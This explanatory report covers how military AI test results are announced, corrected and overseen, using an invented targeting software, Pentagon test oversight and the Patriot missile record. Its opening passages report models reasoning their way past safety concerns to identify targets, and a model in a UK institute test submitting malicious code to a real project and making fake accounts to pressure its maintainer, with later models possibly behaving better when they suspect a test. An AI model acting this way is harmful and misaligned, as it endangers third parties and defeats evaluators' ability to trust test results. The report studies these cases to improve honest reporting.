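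News reports also introduced some confusion. NDTV's version of the Bloomberg story attributes two phrases about setting safety concerns aside to the researchers' prompts, but in the transcripts that Vals AI published, the phrases appear in the models' own reasoning. A model that sets safety concerns aside in its own reasoning has a worse problem than one that follows an instruction to do so. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately, while CNews reports that all of them did so at least sometimes. Both can be true if Terrill counted only the models that usually complied.

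None of this establishes how a military system would behave. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues for testing such systems under the conditions in which armed forces use them. For the Minab images, that would mean adding the maps, intelligence reports, legal checks and human analysts that a real targeting team has, and recording whether anyone removes the school from the list.

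### An incident and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a failure in its own test. The case is civilian, but it shows how to report an event separately from later experiments about it. In July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

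*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the original event and then a series of replays, in which the institute reran the scenario under varied conditions. Logs were needed to establish what the model had done in the original event. The replays could test explanations for its behavior, such as that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought no real person was involved. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against that explanation unless the model disbelieved what it was told.

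Reporters could easily confuse the number of incidents with the attack rate in replays. If a model attacks in 40 of 100 replays, it has still caused only one incident, and the 40% applies to a scenario that the institute chose because it had already gone wrong once. The replays also run with the safeguards off, so ordinary users shouldn't expect that rate.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The institute reported both results together, so readers can see that the models may have attacked less partly because they suspected a test.

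## What should a public announcement say, and how should it be corrected?

Most people hear about a military AI system from a press release or a few sentences of a talk, rather than from a full report like the UK institute's, so the facts they most need have to fit into a paragraph. The table lists ten of these facts, using an invented company, Aldermoor, as an example. Its Lantern software labels each object in a drone's camera images as a missile launcher or an inflatable decoy.

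| What to state | Aldermoor's answer |
|---|---|
| Kind of event | All-computer simulation |
| Whether anything ran | Yes: test L-0417, on 4 May 2026 |
| System and version | Lantern 2.3, without the drone |
| Who ran it | Aldermoor's own engineers |
| Number of runs | 400, with one object in each: 200 launchers and 200 decoys |
| Baseline | 50% for giving the same answer every time; no human comparison |
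| Result | 372 right (93%, 95% interval 90–95%); in fog, 28 of 40 (70%, 55–82%) |
| Conditions not tested | Real launchers, night |
| Who reviewed it | Tarn University checked the scores, for a fee |
| Where the record is | Aldermoor's archive, until 2036 |

The announcement should include the fog result because it could change a buyer's decision. The 40 runs in fog were a tenth of the total but produced 12 of the 28 errors. If fog had made no difference, they would have produced about three. Outside fog, Lantern was right in 344 of 360 runs (96%), so the overall score depends on how much fog Aldermoor chose to simulate. With fog in half of the runs, the same software would score about 83%.

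The baseline matters just as much, since a lopsided mix of objects can make useless software look accurate.

### Two releases of 81 words

Here is a misleading way to announce the result.

> Aldermoor's autonomous drone has proved that it can tell missile launchers from decoys. In extensive tests in sun, rain and fog, its AI was up to 96% accurate, and engineers observed no system failures. The simulation shows that commanders can trust the drone to find the right target in any weather, day or night. "This technology will save soldiers' and civilians' lives," said Dana Holt, Aldermoor's chief executive. The company expects strong interest from armed forces around the world this year.

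An accurate release takes up no more space.

> In a computer simulation with equal numbers of missile launchers and decoys, Aldermoor's Lantern 2.3 software told them apart correctly in 372 of 400 runs (93%, 95% interval 90–95%). In fog, it did so in only 28 of 40 runs (70%, 95% interval 55–82%). No drones flew in the test, and Aldermoor has not tested the software on real launchers, at night or against human analysts. Aldermoor engineers ran the test (L-0417) on 4 May 2026, and Tarn University checked the scores for a fee. Aldermoor will keep the logs until 2036.

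The word "autonomous" had to be removed because no drone took part, and because it can mean that a drone flies itself, chooses its own targets or fires without permission. Lantern only labels images. An announcement about a system that does more should list which decisions the software makes and which need a person's approval.

"Proved" is too strong for any claim about reliability, so the accurate release gives an estimate and its margin instead.

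Someone who reads about a drone in "tests" will probably picture an aircraft over a desert range. The misleading release mentions the simulation two lines later, after the reader has formed that picture. The accurate release opens with "In a computer simulation", adds "No drone flew" for anyone who skipped the opening, and replaces "extensive" with the number of runs.

Lantern scored 96% without fog, but the announcement says "up to 96%" in a sentence that lists fog, so readers will assume that Lantern does about as well in fog. "Up to" also sets no lower limit, so software that scored 96% in sunshine and 10% in all other conditions would still be "up to 96% accurate". An overall score given with the score for the worst important condition is much harder to misread.

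"No system failures" is true if it means that Lantern never crashed, but Lantern mislabelled 28 objects, which most people would call failures. A company that reports "no failures observed" should say what it counts as a failure and give the number of runs in which one could have occurred.

Aldermoor had no evidence for "any weather, day or night", since it ran no night scenes and its results in fog were poor. No run measured whether Lantern saves lives. Holt may hope that it does, but the accurate release leaves that out and gives the date, the reviewer and the location of the logs, so that readers can check the result.

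Finally, "its AI" became "Lantern 2.3". Overly general wording like "its AI" is common in academic work too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, when the researchers had tested only particular models.

An executive order tells US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A release about "an SI targeting system" may therefore describe an ordinary image recogniser like Lantern, and a foreign reporter who takes the term literally will tell readers that the Pentagon has a machine more intelligent than any human. The press office can prevent this by also stating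 what the software does.

### Would anyone print the accurate version?

Press officers often object that caveats keep a story from being covered. Aldermoor's accurate release is duller than the other one, and some editors would ignore it.

Evidence from health news suggests that careful announcements lose less coverage than press officers fear. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 British university press releases with the underlying research and the resulting news. When a release exaggerated what animal experiments meant for people, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release was careful. Exaggerating what a simulation means for combat is a similar error. The exaggerated releases got little or no extra coverage.

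That study could not rule out other differences between the two groups of releases. Adams, Challenger and colleagues addressed this problem with a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), and found no sign that careful wording or an explicit caveat reduced a release's coverage. Numbers also seem to be a fairly safe way to express doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) that giving a numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings reduced it more.

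None of this research was about weapons, and defence reporters may behave differently. The research also doesn't answer a stronger version of the objection, which is about competition. If Aldermoor admits that Lantern works poorly in fog and its rival doesn't disclose its own product's faults, a hurried buyer may choose the rival's worse product. One company can't fix that, but a customer can by requiring every bidder to publish the same ten facts. The Air Force could have done this for the companies in its DASH experiments.

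A caveat such as "Results may vary and further research is needed" is useless to readers because it applies to any result. Aldermoor needs to include only the caveats that could change a decision. The one about fog can go in the headline, such as "Software spots decoys in simulation but struggles in fog".

### What the AI reporting standards add

Researchers and governments have written several guides to reporting tests of civilian AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and produced *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist is used to grade the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test.

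The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models, on 30 January 2026. It took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Under the draft, evaluators should report confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

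*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) builds on the draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments, including those of Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can later claim. For example, Aldermoor measured how well Lantern labels an object already in the picture, so it could not claim that Lantern finds launchers hidden in a forest.

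Several items from these guides would improve military announcements.

| Item | Source | A military version |
|---|---|---|
| A result that would have counted against the claim | STREAM | "Fewer than 360 right answers would have ended the project" |
| Exact version and active safeguards | STREAM | Software version, and any limits on what the drone could attack |
| Who the human comparison group were | STREAM | Officers' training, briefing and time allowed |
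| How far the graders agreed | STREAM | "Two officers gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 plans" |
| Disagreement about what the result means | STREAM | "The test lead considers Lantern ready to fly; the outside reviewer does not" |
| Uncertainty, and a claim no broader than the test | NIST draft | An interval, and "in simulation" in the headline |

The item on disagreement is the most unusual. Military announcements nearly always present a single verdict, but readers would learn a lot from being told when the engineer who ran a test and the person who reviewed it reached different conclusions.

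STREAM also calls for a sample question and the model's answer. Publishing these is harder in military work because a single image could reveal what a drone's camera can see. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

An announcement would make a score like Lantern's easier to interpret by also saying whether a person checks the system's work. Princeton University researchers argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that claims about a system should depend on this. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough as an assistant but not on its own. Lantern's 28 errors would take some time to correct if an analyst checked every label, but if nobody did, some of them could waste a missile or leave a real launcher standing.

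NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report from February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and the two need different calculations, as Executive Gov explained. If Lantern always gives the same answer to the same image, its score on those 400 scenes is exactly 93%, with no uncertainty. The interval of 90–95% applies to new scenes of the same kind and does not cover scenes of a different kind, such as a launcher at night.

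None of these guides was written for weapons, and they leave out questions that matter a great deal in military work, such as whether the simulator matches reality and whether a technician stepped in. The international network's guide excludes red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. NIST has since begun to fill some of the gaps:

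- A draft framework from August 2026 covers many kinds of AI besides language models, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), so it could apply to an image recogniser like Lantern.
- A draft on uplift followed on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) may help with the comparison that the Air Force left out of DASH-3, between crews with the best tool and crews without it.

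STREAM and the NIST guides are voluntary, and civilian developers mostly fall short of such standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the publisher left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairings, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time, which is a good reason to name whoever ran the test.

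### Questions to ask before release

A claim usually passes through several people before the public hears it, and each of them is well placed to catch a different mistake.

| Who | Question | If the answer is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Does the run have an identifier and a date? | Call it a thought experiment and begin with "Suppose" |
| Technical owner, who is responsible for the record | Does every figure match the record, and is the worst result there? | Correct the figure or drop it |
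| Press office | Could someone who reads only the headline come away with a false belief? | Rewrite it, then show it to the technical owner again |
| Conference host | Does the written summary describe the same kind of event as the speaker did? | Ask the speaker before publishing |
| Journalist | What ran, when, and who else can confirm it? | Wait, or tell readers near the top that nobody has produced a record |

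The identifier comes first because it takes seconds to ask for and a thought experiment doesn't have one. Colonel Hamilton could not have supplied one in 2023 because the drone he described was imaginary. But a missing date doesn't prove that no test ran. Only 18.4% of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor checked stated when the model was tested, though nearly all the tests in those papers presumably took place. If a test did run, a speaker who has forgotten the date can look it up.

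A test identifier doesn't show that a claim is true. Aldermoor's misleading release could have included "test L-0417" and still misled readers about fog. The technical owner therefore has to compare the text with the test record, and do so again after the last edit. A press officer might shorten "in simulated tests" to "in tests", and readers would no longer know that the tests were simulated.

Official security review is no substitute for these questions, because its main job is to keep sensitive information out of public statements.

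Journalists have the least time and access, but they can still ask the company to read out the software version and the number of runs from its log. If the company refuses, a newspaper can fairly write, "Aldermoor said its software was 93% accurate but would not say how many times it had tested it." Writing "Aldermoor's software is 93% accurate" would vouch for a figure the newspaper had not checked.

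### Correcting a mistake

Suppose Aldermoor published the misleading release on 12 May and its technical owner noticed the problem a week later. In a good correction, Aldermoor would quote the original wording, explain what was wrong with it and state what remains true.

> Correction, 20 May 2026: On 12 May we wrote that our drone "has proved that it can tell missile launchers from decoys" and that commanders can trust it "in any weather, day or night". This was wrong. No drone flew, we simulated no night scenes, and our software mislabelled 12 of 40 objects in fog. It remains true that the software was right in 372 of 400 simulated runs.

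The last sentence protects Aldermoor as well as its readers. Without it, people might conclude that the company had invented the whole test.

Aldermoor should put the correction at the top of the original page and leave the old text visible below it. If it quietly changed the text, a reader who had seen "any weather" in a newspaper wouldn't find the phrase on the page and might blame the reporter. Deleting the page would be worse, because copies would survive elsewhere and readers would lose the obvious place to check them. However, if the old text includes a detail that could help someone do harm, such as a working method of fooling the software, Aldermoor should remove that detail and note the removal on the page.

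The correction should also be as prominent as the mistake. If Aldermoor announced the result in a headline, a video and an email to 300 reporters, it should use all three again. It should also write separately to the outlets that ran the story, and attach the correction to the test record so that nobody copies the old claim into a later brochure.

Even then, many of the original readers will never see the correction. *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) found that fact-checks on Twitter typically trailed the false stories by 10 to 20 hours. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018) tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false articles. Those were political stories, and the fact-checkers were outsiders. Aldermoor has an advantage over those fact-checkers because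 it knows which reporters received its release and can write to each of them.

People who see a correction may still rely on the mistake. For their 1994 paper *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that there were paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less if they had also learned of another cause, such as arson.

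A correction should replace the false story with an explanation of where it came from. If the correction says only that "the Air Force has run no such simulation", people will still wonder where the killer drone came from. It should also give them an explanation they can remember and repeat, such as "An officer described an imaginary drone to explain how a bad scoring rule could go wrong."

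## Who checks a claim before and after it is published?

Aldermoor corrected its release because its own technical owner noticed the mistake. If the owner had said nothing, an outsider would have had to find it. Several American institutions examine military claims or the weapons behind them, but none routinely checks whether an announcement is true.

| Who | When | What they examine | Must they check the announcement? |
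|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviewers | Before release | Secrets, and conflicts with official policy | No |
| Operational test office | Before full production of a major weapon | The weapon, in realistic conditions | No, though its report may contradict the announcement |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Often after Congress asks | Records, spending and management | Only if it takes up the question |
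| Inspector general | After a complaint, or on the inspector's own initiative | Waste, misconduct and broken rules | Only if the inspector takes up the question |
| Committees of Congress | When members choose | Reports and testimony | No |

### What security review looks for

The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review reads Pentagon material before it is published. Its reviewers follow the Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014, amended 2017). In the security review, they look for secrets, including details that look harmless alone but reveal a secret when combined. In the policy review, they look for conflicts with department or government policy.

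Neither job includes checking figures against test records. Under the instruction, the office has "no responsibility for correcting errors of fact". A reviewer may point out an obvious error, and the author may ignore that advice but must accept any deletion made on security grounds.

The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) sets a policy of giving the public "accurate and timely information". But the organisation that submits a text for review only has to confirm that the text reflects official policy and reveals nothing sensitive, alone or combined with public data. A government official must sign the request to show that the office approves the release, but nobody has to check the numbers first.

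Authors must submit speeches for review at least five working days ahead, articles ten and technical papers fifteen. Reviewers want the full and final text, not notes or slides, so they never see an officer's answers to audience questions.

Colonel Hamilton's 2023 talk about the rogue drone probably fell under these rules, which cover employees whose position or expertise would make listeners take them for official spokespeople. The published accounts don't mention whether anyone reviewed the talk. A review might not have helped. The drone was imaginary, so the story disclosed no classified software, and reviewers could have cleared all of it, including the words "in simulation".

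Review can make an accurate release misleading. Suppose reviewers decide that enemies could use Lantern's poor score in fog to choose when to move their launchers. If the reviewers delete that score but leave "372 of 400 runs", the remaining figure is true but will make buyers overestimate the software. Aldermoor should then drop the overall score too, or disclose that it has left out the score for the worst condition.

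Companies can't always avoid this review, which also covers "defense industry work products", according to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021). A separate directive covers official statements to news organisations, so a press release and a conference paper about the same test may follow different procedures.

### The powers of the operational test office

The operational test office, known as DOT&E, has much more power to find out whether a weapon works. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the President appoints its civilian director with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the director but has to give Congress the reasons. The director can take a concern directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and can see any Pentagon record needed for the job.

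That access includes data on simulations that support operational tests, and evidence that someone has verified and validated those simulations. If a programme manager reports that a drone mistakes decoys for launchers in 8% of simulated missions, the director can ask to see how the simulator's results compared with those from live flights.

For a major weapon, the law prescribes a sequence, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*:

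1. The director approves the plan for operational testing in writing.
2. The testers carry out the tests.
3. The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. Congress receives the same report as the Secretary of Defense, word for word. The Secretary may add comments.
5. Only then can the department make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches.

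An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not satisfy the testing requirement, so a manufacturer can't get a new fighter into full production with simulated victories alone.

These powers concern weapons, and this law does not require a company to withdraw a claim that conflicts with the director's report. Many AI announcements also fall outside the sequence. For example, the Air Force's DASH sprints were experiments, not purchases of a major weapon, so the law did not require the director to report on the 97% score.

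Since December 2025, many new AI programmes have had an alternative route. Congress told the Pentagon to create it for programmes that the Secretary selects and for new programmes involving software and certain related hardware. The table compares the two routes for a programme that the director oversees.

| | Major weapon, traditional route | New software, alternative route |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The director must approve it | The service writes it; the director may not demand prior approval |
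| Initial operational test | Required before full production | Not required |
| Evidence from simulation alone | Not enough | Not ruled out |
| Test data | The director can see relevant records | The government must own all raw data, and the director can see all of it |
| Report to Congress | Before the decision on full production | A summary in the annual report |

The new route makes sense because a single large test suits a missile that will stay the same for years, but not software that may change every week. A director who sees all the raw data might notice a fault that a one-off test would miss. However, the route does not require an independent report to reach Congress before troops depend on the software, and it works only if the director has enough staff to analyse the data.

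### The annual report

The director must also send Congress an annual report by 31 January, including an assessment of any tests programmes skipped or changed. If the report contains restricted information, Congress must also receive a version that anyone may read. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points to another law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

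The latest report came out in March 2026. On 30 July the office's new director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of these reports to readers with a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Henninger had promised senators in 2025 that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

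The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since AI is good at finding patterns in thousands of pages. But it is a weak reason to remove old reports, which any foreign intelligence service could have saved years ago. POGO could still open the files through direct links on 17 August, and has put copies on its own site. The argument is stronger for future reports, although the law already lets the director keep sensitive details in a restricted edition.

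The loss makes claims harder to check because the reports often described weapons' faults, and a journalist could compare those descriptions with what the manufacturer or the service had announced.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO works for Congress, so it is independent of the Pentagon. Its auditors read records, interview officials and judge whether the evidence supports what the Pentagon has told Congress, but they don't test weapons themselves.

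The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but investigates it independently. The inspector's reports are exempt from policy review, so reviewers cannot object that a finding conflicts with official policy. The test office may not hire advisers who helped develop the weapon under test unless the director grants a waiver, and the inspector general helps keep testing independent by reviewing every waiver.

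Both bodies usually arrive late. By then, whether they can settle a dispute depends on what people recorded at the time.

### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

The Patriot air-defence missile became famous in the 1991 Gulf War for defending Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. Its computer could track and engage targets automatically, though it did not use AI in the modern sense. The official estimate of its success rate fell repeatedly after the war.

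| When | Who | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds "intercepted" (98%) |
| Later in 1991 | US Army | Success against about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | About 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |

Part of the fall came from a change in what "intercepted" meant. An Army general later told Congress that the word had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky. So Bush's figure did not count destroyed warheads, though most people who heard it must have thought it did.

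The Army's later figures did concern successful defence, but the evidence for them was poor. American commanders in Saudi Arabia had decided against using data recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Investigators sometimes reached craters days or weeks after the impact. The Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, so falling debris didn't prove that a Patriot had hit one.

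GAO looked for stronger evidence, such as Scud wreckage with holes from Patriot fragments, or radar data showing debris just after a Patriot exploded. It found such evidence for about 9% of engagements, which would be about four of the 42 in Bush's speech. The Army had high confidence in about 25%. For the rest of that 25%, radar data could show that a Patriot had come close to a Scud, but not that it had come close enough to destroy the warhead.

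The 9% is the share of engagements with strong proof of success, though it is often misread as the Patriot's success rate. Some of the others may have succeeded without leaving such proof. GAO concluded that the data did not exist to say conclusively how well the Patriot had performed.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to fill the gap with television footage and saw almost no successful hits. Defenders of the Patriot replied that the cameras were too slow. If a Patriot and a Scud approach each other at 3 kilometres per second, they get 100 metres closer between frames at 30 frames per second. The footage was still useful evidence that many Scud warheads had reached the ground and exploded, but it could seldom show exactly what had happened in the air.

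GAO was far more certain about one failure, on 25 February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at a Scud that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so it cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

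Auditors could explain that failure because anyone can repeat the calculation. They could not establish the success rate, however independent or expert they were, because nobody had made the records they needed. They also reported 19 months after Bush's speech, long after the public had formed its opinion.

### The test office after the cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the operational test office and ended its contractor support. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year. The published staff figures differ because they are counts of different things.

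| Source | Before | After | What the figures count | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) | About 94 | 46 | All staff, including 15 in uniform | 51% |
| Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing GAO | 126 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant | 76% |
| Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) | 106 | 30 | Filled civilian posts before, authorised posts after | 72% |
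| GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), total of its table by area | 89 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts in the areas listed | 66% |

The sources give roughly similar figures for the civilian posts that remained in June 2025, about 30, but different figures for the number before the cut. Vacancies explain the difference between 126 and 106. The total of 89 may leave out posts outside the listed areas. The magazine's 94 includes people in uniform but is still lower than the 106, so it can't be a complete count for the same date. The 74% cut that members of Congress often quote is within the range these counts imply.

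The office has since recovered a little, but unevenly. By January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to GAO's table. Cyber testing was back to nine of its original ten posts, but land warfare had only five of 19.

The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because the lists had different dates. Not every removal meant a loss of oversight, because some programmes had ended or merged with others. In other cases, the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the programme.

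As a rough measure of workload, GAO's figures work out to about 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the cuts, 5.8 just after them and 3.8 in January 2026. Even after shedding a third of its programmes, the office had nearly 30% more per post than before the cuts. Staff also told GAO that they had to cover kinds of weapon they weren't expert in, and Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise.

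The cuts also interrupted access to test records. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research contractor, manages the Pentagon's central store of raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, the office's staff had trouble reaching the data for about two months. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store.

Fast-track programmes get the least attention. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a route for developing and fielding weapons quickly, according to the letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Some of the rest may be too small or simple to need oversight, but the number alone is not enough to tell.

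Congress may reverse some of this. The House version of the 2027 defence bill, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, has a section on deputy directors of the test office, posts that the reorganisation abolished. Defense Daily reported that negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November. Senator Jack Reed, who called the cuts "reckless", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

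### The case for less testing

Hegseth argued that the office slowed the delivery of weapons by doing redundant work that the law did not require. A company may test a drone, the programme manager's engineers may test it again, and the service's operational testers may then repeat many of the same flights. If each round takes three months and half of it duplicates earlier work, troops wait months longer than necessary, and in a war that delay can also kill people.

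People who valued the office have accepted part of this argument. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense", but he also called it an honest broker in the eyes of Congress. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early.

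DOT&E now favours fewer separate rounds of testing. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, then its acting head, promised to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals. The office plans to use data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's own tests. The overhaul could affect the manuals on AI and simulation described earlier, but Quade also wrote that simulations still need rigorous and continuous checking against physical tests.

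Using a contractor's test data saves the government time only if it can trust the data. Suppose a company runs 400 flights and the government repeats 40 of them, chosen at random. If the results match, the government has good reason to believe the other 360 without repeating them. Repeating none would save another 40 flights but leave the government with no independent check on the company's results.

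The Pentagon has not shown how much delay the office caused. Members of Congress wrote in August 2026 that the department had still provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. It could start by listing the tests that repeated earlier ones and how many weeks each added. Duplication is a plausible reason for reform, but without such a list it does not adequately justify a cut of this size.

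### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 adds to this pressure through its Barrier Removal Board and its 30-day target for new commercial models. The board can waive the department's own rules but not laws, so it could not take away the test director's access to records.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 reinforced the strategy. According to War on the Rocks, it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also makes assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. It orders standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, but it does not put an office in charge of assurance or direct any money to it.

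War on the Rocks argues that nobody in the Pentagon can independently test general-purpose models on the scale required. The Responsible AI Office took on much of the work but lost staff, and the operational test office has not adapted its methods to models that change every few months.

Some arithmetic supports the worry. The Pentagon now allows eight companies' models on its most secret networks. If each company releases a new model every three months, one will arrive about every 11 days. Testers given 30 days for each model would then always have two or three evaluations under way. Reading the full transcripts of 200 long agent runs could take 500 hours, as calculated earlier, so five full-time reviewers would need two and a half weeks for the reading alone.

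Testing is still possible within the deadline, because testers could prepare questions and simulations in advance and run them on each new model in a day or two. It takes longer to find failures that nobody thought of and to learn how officers behave when a model gives them confident but wrong advice. The department could let staff use a new model for routine paperwork after the quick tests, but not for targeting until the slower ones are complete.

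In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The rules covered general needs such as cybersecurity well, but gave programme managers weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to notice that its performance is drifting, or how to trace which data and version produced a result. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show that any real programme has gone wrong. It does suggest that two careful managers could keep very different records, which would make their claims hard to compare.

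Under its fast approach, the department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but War on the Rocks reports that the department missed it and has made no statement about their status. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether less testing has brought useful systems to troops sooner.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It makes senior officers in the ministry's main organisations responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. Throughout a system's life, including after it enters service, teams must assess its risks and gather evidence that it is dependable.

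Most of this checking happens inside the ministry. Unlike the United States, Britain has no test director who must by law send the legislature an unedited verdict before full production. The National Audit Office examines defence spending for Parliament, much as GAO does for Congress, and parliamentary committees can question ministers. JSP 936 is public, but it does not require a public annual report on how well each AI system performed.

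The ministry does sometimes publish bad news about a weapon. In December 2021 it released a review of its Ajax armoured vehicle, whose noise and vibration had put soldiers' health at risk during trials. The disclosure was valuable, but it came after the problem had become a public scandal. A yearly report on every major programme is harder for the ministry to avoid, and readers can more easily spot what is missing.

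NATO mainly sets common principles and leaves most testing to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy listed six principles of responsible use, including reliability and traceability, and in 2022 the alliance created a review board to turn them into practical standards. In a revised strategy in 2024, NATO called for a shared network of testing facilities. The public can read the principles and a summary of the strategy.

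| | Who checks | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Services, operational test office, GAO, inspector general | Rules and many audits; annual test reports until July 2026 |
| Britain | Ministry of Defence, National Audit Office, Parliament | Rules, audits and occasional reviews |
| NATO | Mostly member states | Principles and a summary of the strategy |

When NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System, it emphasised that the purchase had taken only six months. It did not publish an accuracy figure, so an auditor had no performance claim to check.

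## How can a claim be checked when the details are secret?

Sometimes a government publishes a figure for how well a weapon works but keeps the evidence secret. It may have a good reason, since an enemy that learned of a drone's weakness in fog could move its launchers on foggy mornings. But readers who can't see the report must rely on the government's word, and the government wants the drone to look good. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, House Oversight Democrats (2022) accepted that the Pentagon must protect sensitive details about weapons, but warned that more secrecy means less accountability for whether the weapons work.

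The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because only some of what a test report contains would help an enemy.

| Part of the report | Usually safe to publish | Often secret |
|---|---|---|
| Event | That a run took place, and when | The site or unit, if it reveals a hidden programme |
| Simulator | Its type, such as all-computer or with people in the loop | How it represents enemy weapons |
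| Size | Runs started, completed and aborted | The settings of each run |
| Result | Whether the system met a goal set in advance | Ranges, thresholds and the conditions in which it fails |
| Review | Who reviewed the test, for how long, and what they saw | Their detailed findings |

An enemy could infer from a sudden burst of test runs that a weapon is nearly ready, so in such cases testers might give only the year of the tests or publish six months late. But if the Air Force can safely announce that 97% of an AI tool's plans were workable, it is hard to see how publishing the total number of plans would help an enemy.

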